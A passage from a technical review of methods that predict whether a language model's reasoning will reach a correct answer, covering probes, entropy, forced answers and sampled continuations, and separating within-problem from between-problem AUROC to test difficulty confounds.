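A third predictor did better than both. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each question's text into a vector, which contains nothing about the model under test, and trained classifiers on these vectors and the tested model's past results. A linear classifier reached 0.76 to 0.85 and beat the probe for five of the six models, while boosted decision trees reached 0.83 to 0.90 and beat it for all six. Part of this lead may come from the classifiers, since decision trees can fit patterns that the probe, a difference between two averages, cannot. But on trivia, at least, the results are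 no evidence that the hidden states contain more than the question's text does. The paper's case for a signal specific to the model is that the same direction usually outperformed the embeddings on other sets of factual questions. The direction failed, however, on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with BERT, an older and much smaller language model often used to classify text. They prompted two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to reason step by step on three kinds of mathematics problem: multiple-choice algebra (the AQuA dataset), olympiad problems and Chinese school exercises. For each model and dataset, they assembled 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems. The model had solved half of them, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The probe was a small neural network that took the last token's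 hidden state as input. They also ran it on responses cut off partway through. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model and problems | BERT, before generation | Probe, before generation | Probe, halfway | Probe, 90% | Probe, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, school | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
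| Mistral, algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, school | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Before generation, the probe beat BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so each of the three smallest gaps is weak evidence on its own. The probe may also have had a small unfair advantage, because Afzal and colleagues trained one probe per layer, published test scores for all of them, and seem to have reported the best.

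The larger gaps are probably real, but they do not show that the model evaluates itself. An 8-billion-parameter model represents a mathematics problem far better than BERT does, so its hidden states would be better for predicting anything about the problem, including its difficulty.

### What the first part of the trace adds

Afzal and colleagues expected the prediction to improve as the model wrote more of its solution. In two of the six cases, Llama on olympiad and school problems, it did not improve significantly. The biggest late gain was for Mistral on algebra, because Mistral often wrote that the question might contain a mistake when its result matched none of the multiple-choice options. BERT could also detect such remarks, and its accuracy rose to 71.8% on the whole responses.

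Early predictions may succeed because the model has already worked out the answer. To test this, the researchers took 100 of Llama's olympiad responses, chosen so that half reached the right answer when complete. They stopped each response after 30% of the text and told Llama to answer at once. It was right 18 times, about the same as the 19 it got right with no reasoning. The probe predicted whether the complete response would be right with 73.8% accuracy at the same point. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise finds that early hidden states can predict final correctness before the model can answer from the prefix. However, the forced answers in the Llama test were unreliable. Even after 99% of the text, only 57 of 100 matched the answer Llama gave when left to finish.

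These were ordinary models writing at most 512 tokens. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) studied a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, from the first few tokens of its trace. He had the model attempt 750 easy problems (levels 1 and 2 of 5) and 750 hard ones (levels 4 and 5) from the MATH benchmark, once each. At fixed points from 4 to 512 tokens into the trace, he pooled the final-layer hidden states of the last four tokens, compressed them to at most 128 numbers, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be right.

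After only four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. A baseline using prefix length and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens. David concludes that the model's "internal self-assessment of success tends to emerge after only a few tokens."

His choice of problems makes a high score easier to get. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that knew only which group a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. The probe therefore detected more than the group, but two levels of MATH still cover a wide range of difficulty, so it could have been detecting differences in difficulty within each group.

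The probe's performance declined later in the trace, even though the model had done more of the work by then. David's explanation is that the set of problems changes, because traces on easy problems tend to be short and drop out of the data when they end. Of the 1,500 prefixes at four tokens, 566 were left at 512, mostly from hard problems that the model got wrong. Within each difficulty group, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the decline does not mean that the hidden states lost information about the outcome. But if losing the easy problems lowers the pooled score, the contrast between easy and hard problems probably accounted for part of the higher score at the start.

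David also found that the early AUROC stayed above 0.84 when he restricted the analysis to long traces, which is some evidence that the probe was not just separating short traces from long ones. However, more than a third of the traces reached his 512-token limit, and many of those probably ended before the model reached an answer. If he counted them as failures, the probe was partly predicting whether the model would finish within the limit.

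### Does more reasoning make the outcome harder to predict?

A model that reasons longer has more chances to correct an error or introduce one, so its success might be harder to predict from the prompt. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. They sampled five answers per problem, took the most common one, and trained probes on the prompt to predict whether it was right. They chose the best probe after trying every layer and each of the last few prompt tokens, which are formatting markers that follow the problem.

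Averaged over three datasets, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that longer reasoning preserves the signal but makes it harder for a linear probe to extract, though the results for each dataset do not support this well.

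| Test set | Number of problems | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | Network, low effort | Network, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.763 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.769 | 0.858 |

The linear probe did not get worse on MATH. Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME, as does all of the network's advantage. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC there depends on where each probe ranked the two failures. Without AIME, the linear probe does better at high effort, averaging 0.77 to the network's 0.72.

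A larger set of 2,975 problems from the AMC, an American contest for secondary-school students, gives better evidence of a decline. The linear probe's AUROC on these problems fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as effort increased. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict the share of attempts that succeed, instead of a single right-or-wrong label, the rank correlation with the true share fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The network did worse, with its correlation falling from 0.44 to 0.11. The labels may explain some of the drop. With only five attempts per problem, a stronger model gets all five right on many problems, which leaves fewer differences for the probe to rank.

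The AMC problems also come with a difficulty score based on how students performed. Probes predicted this human score at every effort level, with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84. As effort increased, the probe for the model's own success made predictions that were less related to human difficulty, but they still predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did, so this probe had learned something more specific than which problems look hard to people. The model also wrote longer traces on problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably.

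### Self-assessment or difficulty

In these results, the probe may detect the model's own estimate of its chances. Or the hidden states may encode features of the problem, and the probe has learned which features go with failure for this model. In that case, the model need not represent anything about itself. A teacher who has marked a student's past tests could make similar predictions without access to the student's thoughts.

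Some of the evidence could reflect either the model's confidence or the question's difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions to which some models replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores of all, lower than questions the models tried and got wrong. They suggest that the probe's direction also represents confidence. But a question that makes a model give up is usually obscure, and a probe that measured only difficulty would also score it low. The researchers had also labelled "I don't know" replies as wrong answers in training, which pushes the scores of such questions down. On a set of questions about birth years, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whose dates any model is likely to have seen many times.

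It is more informative to compare how well a model's own hidden states and another model's predict its success. If the model has a private assessment of its chances, its own states should predict better. Ashuach and colleagues found little difference on ordinary test sets, but they point out that the models they compared were both right or both wrong on about three quarters or more of the questions. A probe on one model can therefore predict the other model's results by predicting those of the first. Among questions that only one model answered correctly, a model's own states had a small but consistent advantage on factual ones, typically 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC, and no advantage on mathematics. One plausible reason is that factual success depends on what a particular model has memorized, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely the same for all models.

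*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own correctness and each other's. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness, even from the question alone. These results support the difficulty interpretation, particularly for mathematics, but none comes from a model partway through a long reasoning trace.

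The most direct test would compare two attempts at the same problem, but this is impossible before the first token because both attempts get the same score. The experiments by Afzal, Moreno Cencerrado and David also had no second attempt that could have ended differently. In all three, the model attempted each problem once and always chose its most probable next token.

Once the model has sampled some tokens, comparing attempts at the same problem can help show whether a probe detects how the current attempt is going or only how difficult the problem is. Suppose a model succeeds on one of two attempts. If the probe detects how each attempt is going, it should tend to score the successful one higher, giving an AUROC above 0.5 within the problem. If it detects only difficulty, the scores should be about equal or differ in ways unrelated to the outcome, and the AUROC should be close to 0.5.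 The comparison works only after the attempts diverge. If two traces start with the same four tokens, their hidden states at that point are identical, so no probe could tell them apart. Bulut has since reconstructed David's experiment on data with many attempts per problem. Kirin has compared answers to the same question 48 tokens into the reasoning of a looped model, which runs the same layers several times.

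### Choosing a model for each problem

For some purposes it does not matter which reading is right. A developer with several models can send each problem to a cheap one if it will probably succeed, and to an expensive one if not. This is called routing, and it needs only a good estimate of how hard the problem is for each model. Lugoloobi and colleagues pick the model with the highest value of

p − λc

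where *p* is the probe's estimate of the model's chance of success, *c* is the model's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a small model has an 80% chance and a cost of 0.1, and a large one has a 95% chance and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1 the values are 0.79 and 0.85, and the problem goes to the large model. With λ = 0.2 they are 0.78 and 0.75, and it goes to the small one.

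The router chose between two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. On MATH, it reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, compared with 92.0% for $40.00 when GPT-OSS answered everything at high effort. The paper's claim of a 70% saving rests on this comparison. However, GPT-OSS at medium effort reached 91.4% on its own for $11.78, so a developer could have had most of the benefit without a probe. A router that predicted perfectly which models would succeed could have reached 95.7% for about $6. On GSM8K, the router did no better than the cheapest good model. It helped more on AIME 2025, where it matched the best model's 93.3% for about a third less money, but that test has only 30 problems.

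If difficulty is largely shared between models, one open model can provide the hidden states for this kind of routing, so the router doesn't need the weights of every model in the pool. *LLM Router* uses open models to predict whether closed ones will succeed. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) takes hidden states from Qwen3-4B, a small model, and uses a separate probe for each candidate to predict whether it will succeed. Further probes on the same states predict how long each candidate's output will be, since the cost of an answer is roughly proportional to its length.

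A developer could use the same estimate to decide when to allow more reasoning or ask a person to check the answer. The estimate cannot help with decisions about a particular attempt, such as whether to abandon a trace that has gone wrong or which of five answers to keep. Those decisions require a probe that detects differences between attempts at the same problem.

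## Signals that need no trained probe

Several signals can rank attempts without the labelled traces and training run that a probe needs. One is the probability the model assigns to each of its own tokens, which it already computes during generation. Others come from forcing an answer partway through a trace, or from having the model finish the same prefix several times and comparing the results. These signals also serve as baselines that a probe should beat.

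### Token probabilities and entropy

The log-probability of the token *s* that the model samples at position *t* is

ℓₜ = log p(sₜ | problem, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

It is 0 for a token that was certain, and more negative the less likely the token was. Entropy takes in the whole distribution, meaning the probabilities of every token in the model's vocabulary, instead of the sampled token alone:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

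The sum runs over every token *v*. If only two tokens are possible, the distribution (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 with natural logarithms, and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.693, the maximum for two tokens. The distribution (0.1, 0.9) also has 0.325, because entropy doesn't depend on which token is more likely.

Both measures describe the next token, which may have little to do with the answer. A model working out 17 − 3 × (2 − 6) might, from its current prefix, end with 29 half the time and 5 half the time, so the entropy of its answer is 0.693 nats. If it has just written "so the final", it might give "answer" a probability of 0.99 as the next word, and the entropy of that choice is only 0.056 nats. A model may also be equally likely to write "so" or "therefore" next, yet reach 29 nine times in ten whichever it picks.

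Averaging over many tokens removes some of this noise, but the average is still a weak predictor of correctness. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) had an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solve 300 GSM8K problems step by step. The average log-probability of the first step had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with whether the final answer was right. When Zhao converted the averages to a 0-to-1 scale, all 300 confidences fell between 0.802 and 0.818, although the model solved only 63% of the problems. The calibration error grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Harder problems may explain that increase, since only long solutions have an eighth step and harder problems probably take more steps.

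*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) scores a response by the share of its tokens whose log-probability is above the response's mean. On two Qwen models, accuracy was 31.4% higher in the highest-scoring quarter of responses than in the lowest, but the highest-scoring quarter also used 57% fewer tokens. The score may therefore reflect length as much as correctness. It also depends on the mean over the finished response, so it is not available partway through a trace.

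### Entropy over the course of a trace

Entropy tends to fall as a trace proceeds, and two 2026 studies found that it falls more steeply in correct traces. *ERR+* (2026) shows this with running averages for groups of correct and incorrect traces. Group averages can differ clearly even when individual traces overlap heavily, so they do not show how well the pattern predicts whether a single trace will be correct.

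Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, directly tested how well uncertainty curves predict correct answers in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They summarized each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression classifier trained on these features had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81 on GSM8K, depending on the model. Self-certainty, an untrained score that averages how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, reached 0.49 to 0.73. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the trained classifier ranged from 0.52, near chance, to 0.80.

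The classifier still reached up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens of a GSM8K trace. Those tokens may cover much of the trace, because an ordinary model may need only a few hundred to solve a school word problem. The models also attempted each problem only once, so the classifier could have scored well by detecting easy problems.

Some of the features take a lot of computation. One of the three uncertainty measures needs a gradient with respect to all the model's parameters at every token. Grünefeld and colleagues computed each measure for both the next token and the final answer. The final-answer features take a second pass through the model at each step and require knowing the final answer in advance, so they can't be used during a live attempt. Most of the predictive power came from the next-token features, which can be.

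### Averages over a sliding window

An average over a whole trace can hide a short stretch of trouble, and it is complete only when the trace is. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, address both problems by averaging over a moving window. They start from a measure they call token confidence, which uses the *k* most likely next tokens:

Cₜ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pₜ(j)

This number is high when one token dominates, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities and very negative logarithms. With *k* = 2, the distribution (0.9, 0.1) gives 1.20 and (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.69. Group confidence is the average of Cₜ over the most recent *n* tokens, typically 2,048, and the lowest group confidence is its minimum over the trace. If a 20,000-token trace has a confidence of 15 except for one stretch of 2,000 tokens at 10, its overall average is 14.5, while the lowest 2,000-token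 average is 10. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens of the trace.

Fu and colleagues used these scores to choose among many attempts at the same problem. They sampled 512 traces, kept the 10% with the highest tail confidence, and took a weighted vote on the answer. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT contest (HMMT), this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 83.9%, from 69.6% with an ordinary majority vote. Qwen3-32B barely changed, going from 63.3% to 62.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Their headline result was 99.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.0% for the majority vote, a difference of about one problem in 30. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) replaces the formulas with a model trained to read the confidence curve, and reports only modest gains in voting.

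These votes do not show what the score detects. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested the score on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, with 16 attempts at each of 200 MATH problems and 300 GSM8K problems. The AUROCs below compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot raise them.

| Score | MATH | GSM8K |
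|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of the trace's length, then ranked the attempts by the residuals, which carried no useful signal. Part of the reason is that confidence drifts slowly and has more chances to drift low in a longer trace, so its minimum falls even if the reasoning is no worse. Within single MATH traces, the lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 as the prefix grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the same confidence values to destroy the slow drift, the minimum fell by only 0.15.

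The audit covers one small model, and only 31 of the MATH problems had both correct and incorrect answers. Fu and colleagues used larger models and harder problems, where confidence may add more. Length can serve as a baseline only for finished traces, because unfinished attempts cut at the same token count are equally long. Mallappa's closest test of prediction partway through an attempt was a simulation that stopped attempts when their confidence dropped. On MATH, with half the compute needed to run all 16 attempts, the best stopping rule reached 88.4% accuracy, while sampling fewer attempts reached 90.0%. On GSM8K, the methods performed about equally well.

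### Forced answers

A more direct way to find out what answer a trace is leading to is to force the model to answer early. Bulut credits the method to Lanham and colleagues, who used it to measure how much a model's written reasoning matters. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a reasoning model. The researcher takes the problem and the trace up to some point, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete it. Repeating this after each reasoning step gives a sequence of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning.

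On multiple-choice questions, a forced answer takes one token. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length and recorded the probability of each option's letter:

p_d(y) = p(y | problem, first d% of the trace)

The forced answer is the letter with the highest probability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, it was right, depending on the model, 30.8% to 42.3% of the time with no reasoning and 49.0% to 73.1% with the full trace.

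Ballon and colleagues checked that the gain came from the traces' content. On GPQA Diamond and the larger MMLU-Pro benchmark, the full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. The same number of random tokens changed it by −4 to +4 points, and a trace from another question changed it by −18 to +3. The original trace with its tokens shuffled added 0 to 11 points, so the words carry some information about the answer even out of order.

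The probability of the forced answer is less helpful than the answer itself. It rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones. The average gap in probability between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. A threshold such as 0.9 will therefore probably accept a larger share of the wrong answers late in a trace than early on.

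The wording of the request can also distort the result. Qwen3-8B often put its answer in a LaTeX box near the end of its trace, and this formatting pushed its forced answers toward option A, which lowered its measured accuracy over the last tenth of the trace. To check for this distortion, researchers can compare the answer forced at the very end with the one the model gives on its own.

Outside multiple choice, an answer may run to several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. If the model writes 29 as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability is 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so a per-token average is easier to compare across answers of different lengths. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes one method that averages the entropy over the answer's tokens and another, DEER, that forces a trial answer at words such as "wait" and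 compares its confidence with a threshold. DEER can choose these cut points without the finished trace, which Ballon and colleagues' design needs to find each tenth.

*Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) uses a test that takes even less compute. It adds the marker that ends the thinking and computes the entropy of the next token, without generating an answer. This entropy stabilizes as the model's success rate stops improving. The entropy of tokens inside the trace is much noisier and has no clear relation to the success rate, which is consistent with the difference between uncertainty about a word and uncertainty about an answer.

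### Agreement between sampled continuations

Forcing an answer cuts off any remaining reasoning, whereas sampling continuations lets the model finish. The continuations' success rate can be used to estimate the continuation value, but only if the right answer is known. In ordinary use it isn't, so we can only measure agreement, the share of continuations that reach each answer.

Zhao sampled five short completions after each step and computed the entropy of their answers. When the entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% otherwise. Three further runs with different random seeds gave smaller gaps, of 5 to 14 percentage points. The figures were 93.2% and 81.7% on the full GSM8K test set, and they were 63.7% and 30.4% on 500 MATH problems.

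Sampling noise and solution length both complicate this measure. The entropy is 0 when all five answers agree and 0.50 when one differs, so a single stray sample can break the pattern. If each completion has a 95% chance of giving the main answer, at least one of the five will differ 23% of the time. A break is more likely in solutions with more steps. In the first 300 problems, ranking solutions by length did about as well overall as ranking them by the entropy pattern (areas under the risk-coverage curve of 0.310 and 0.311). The pattern still predicted correctness after Zhao controlled for length and for agreement between separate attempts, so it probably carries some information that those two measures don't.

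Generating continuations uses many more tokens than forcing an answer. Zhao's procedure used about 1,500 tokens per question, for solutions of at most 512 tokens. Long reasoning traces need longer continuations. Bulut's first four continuations for a single prefix could use 4,096 reasoning tokens, while a forced letter uses one.

### When falling uncertainty means progress

The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness in Zhao's data. It was slightly larger for wrong answers, apparently because some solutions converged quickly on a wrong one. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, explain when falling entropy should track correctness. For each step *k* they define two quantities:

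δₖ = answer entropy before the step − answer entropy after it

Δₖ = log(probability of the right answer after the step / probability before it)

δₖ measures whether the model has become more certain, and Δₖ measures whether it has moved toward the right answer. Their assumption is that Δₖ is positive on average over the steps where δₖ is positive. This isn't mathematically guaranteed. If the probabilities of 29 (the right answer) and 5 go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the entropy falls by 0.37 and Δₖ is 0.59. If they go to (0.1, 0.9), the entropy falls by the same amount but Δₖ is −1.61. If every step were one of these two kinds, the assumption would hold only if more than 73% of them favoured 29.

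Across sixteen open-weight models and four benchmarks, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that falling entropy did not reliably accompany a rising probability of the right answer in base models, which are trained only to predict text. The link was generally stronger after training on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, but could weaken on tasks too hard for the model. Entropy may therefore be least trustworthy on these hard tasks, where a warning would help most. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) finds that traces with similar entropy curves can move between answers in quite different ways, so it recommends tracking each answer's probability.

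### How hidden states move

The remaining signals use hidden states, but with a formula instead of a trained probe. Each formula measures how the hidden states change, either between layers or between tokens.

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, follow one token from layer to layer. They measure the size of each change, which they call velocity, and add up the sizes to get the arc length:

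v_ℓ = ‖h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ‖

S = Σ_ℓ v_ℓ

Damirchi and colleagues also measured the angle between successive changes. Velocity did best on Llama-3.1-8B, but no measure worked consistently across datasets, and on Qwen2.5-14B none came close to the accuracy of picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. They therefore trained an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence in order, on the full change vectors. They report that it transfers between datasets better than ordinary probes. However, it needs labels, as a probe does, and they tested it on complete candidate answers, not unfinished traces.

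Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, stay at one layer and follow the hidden state from token to token. Their main measure is directness, the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path:

D = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has length 7 and ends 5 away from its start, so its directness is 5/7, or 0.71. Longer paths tend to score lower simply because they are longer. For a path of *T* equal steps in random directions, directness is roughly 1/√T, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

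In raw data from programming, mathematics and logic problems, harder problems had less direct paths. Once Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of directness that length predicts, harder problems had more direct paths. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median rank correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41, compared with −0.04 for ordinary models. In mathematics it was only 0.05. These correlations do not show that directness can separate a good attempt from a bad one, because they concern how hard a problem is and the researchers averaged over five attempts at each problem.

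Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, compared correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They found that the two follow similar paths in the early steps and diverge late, which limits how early a measure of this kind could give a warning.

### What each signal costs

In the table below, only the last two signals need a trained classifier. The compute listed for each signal applies only if the server has saved its computation on the prefix. Otherwise, the server must process the prefix again at every cut.

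| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of sampled tokens | Probability of each sampled token | Almost none | How predictable the text was to the model |
| Entropy of the next token | Full next-token distribution | Almost none | How open the choice of the next token is |
| Windowed token confidence | Probabilities of the top *k* tokens | Almost none | Sustained uncertainty about wording; its minimum also tracks trace length |
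| Forced answer and its probability | Ability to cut and extend a trace; token probabilities | One to a few tokens per cut | The answer the model would give now, and how strongly it favours it |
| Agreement between continuations | Ability to continue from a cut trace | *K* continuations per prefix | How far the outcome is settled, right or wrong |
| Share of continuations that succeed | The same, plus the right answer | *K* continuations per prefix, plus grading | Continuation value |
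| Directness, velocity or arc length | Hidden states | Storage and simple arithmetic | Amount and shape of internal change; directness also depends on length and difficulty |
| Shape of the uncertainty curve | Next-token distributions and labelled traces | A small classifier; gradients for some features | Likely correctness, possibly through difficulty |
| Layer-to-layer changes read by an LSTM | Hidden states and labelled answers | Training and running a small network | Likely correctness of a complete answer |

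## Checking whether a probe reads the attempt or only the problem

Most studies of correctness probes pool attempts at many problems and compute one AUROC for all of them, so a high score may reflect only the difficulty of the problems. Bulut derives a formula that separates the pairs of attempts that can be ranked by problem difficulty from those that can't, then tests whether the first few tokens of a trace predict whether its answer will be correct.

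### Splitting the AUROC into two parts

An AUROC is the average result over pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, with ties counting half. In some pairs both attempts are at the same problem, and in the rest they are at different problems. Call the numbers of these pairs N_same and N_diff, and call the average results AUROC_within and AUROC_between. The total over all pairs is N_same × AUROC_within + N_diff × AUROC_between. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

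AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

where λ = N_same / (N_same + N_diff) is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. The formula holds for any score and any dataset. A predictor that uses only the problem ties on every same-problem pair, so its AUROC_within is exactly 0.5.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) illustrates this with ten attempts at each of two problems. Nine attempts at the easy problem are correct, and one at the hard problem is. Score A depends only on the problem, giving 1 to every attempt at the easy one and 0 to every attempt at the hard one. Score B, added here for contrast, gives correct attempts 0.4 and incorrect attempts 0.3 on the easy problem, and 0.8 and 0.7 on the hard one. It always ranks correct attempts above incorrect ones at the same problem, but it scores every attempt at the hard problem above every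 attempt at the easy one.

| Correct attempt from | Incorrect attempt from | Pairs | Total for score A | Total for score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Hard | Hard | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Easy | Hard | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Hard | Easy | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All pairs | | 100 | 90 | 19 |

In 18 of the 100 pairs, both attempts are at the same problem, so λ is 0.18. Score A cannot distinguish two attempts at the same problem, yet its pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Score B always ranks a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.19. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) connects this effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data reverses within the groups, and warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of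 two methods.

Same-problem pairs become rarer as a dataset grows. With 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones of the same kind, score A still has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but λ falls to 0.0036. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on two AIME contests and GPQA Diamond, and found that on average 99.05% of pairs came from different problems. One of their scores was the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely next token, averaged over the trace. Its AUROC was 0.583 on same-problem pairs and 0.801 on different-problem pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the different-problem value.

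When the model attempts each problem only once, as in the early-prediction experiments by Afzal, Moreno Cencerrado and David, λ is 0. Without further controls, those scores therefore cannot show that a probe detected anything about a particular attempt.

A high AUROC_between does not prove that a probe uses difficulty, either, because a perfect detector of failing attempts would also rank every pair from different problems correctly. The formula only sorts pairs by whether they come from the same problem, so it can't show what information the probe used to rank them. To find out, researchers with one attempt per problem can check whether the probe improves on a question-only baseline, and those with several attempts per problem can measure AUROC_within directly.

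### How well difficulty alone can predict success

Bulut used a public collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 mathematics problems to estimate how well problem difficulty alone can predict whether an attempt is right. He scored each attempt by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt was right. This predictor uses neither the trace nor the text of the question, yet its AUROC was 0.873. The published probes that Bulut compares it with range from 0.79 to 0.95.

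The result is not confined to mathematics. On 64 GPQA Diamond science questions, each with 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

These figures show that difficulty could produce scores as high as the published ones, but not that it did. The proxy uses the outcomes of other attempts, which a probe can't access, and the probe may use information that the proxy lacks. The proxy's score also depends on the dataset. Its AUROC would be 1 if the model always solved half the problems and never solved the rest, but the proxy would provide no useful information if all the problems were equally difficult.

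Within a problem, a proxy of this kind also ranks incorrect attempts above correct ones, because it leaves each attempt out of its own average. In the worked example, a correct attempt at the easy problem has eight correct attempts among the other nine, while the incorrect attempt has nine. The same reversal happens on the hard problem. The proxy's AUROC_within is therefore 0, although it contains no information about individual attempts, and its pooled AUROC is 0.81 instead of 0.90. The right reference for "no information" within a problem is 0.5, not the proxy's score.

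### The four-token result, repeated within problems

David's probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. To test whether such a probe can distinguish attempts at the same problem, Bulut reconstructed the experiment with a public set of 128 MATH problems, each attempted 256 times by the 7B distilled Qwen. He ran the recorded text through a 4-bit version of the model (with weights stored at lower precision) instead of generating new traces. He then collected the last-layer hidden states and trained a linear probe on the last four tokens at ten points in the trace. He split the data by problem, so no problem appeared in both the training and test data.

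Bulut computed the pooled AUROC from eight attempts at each of the 128 problems, and the within-problem AUROC from all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect answers. The table shows six of the ten points. In the last two columns, he weights each problem's AUROC by the number of failures on that problem.

| Tokens into the trace | Pooled | Within problem | Within problem, centred probe |
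|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

At four tokens the pooled result matches David's, while the within-problem result is at chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527. This is not surprising so early, since attempts by one model often open with the same few words. The later rows are more informative because attempts have usually diverged by 128 tokens, and the probe still can't predict which will succeed.

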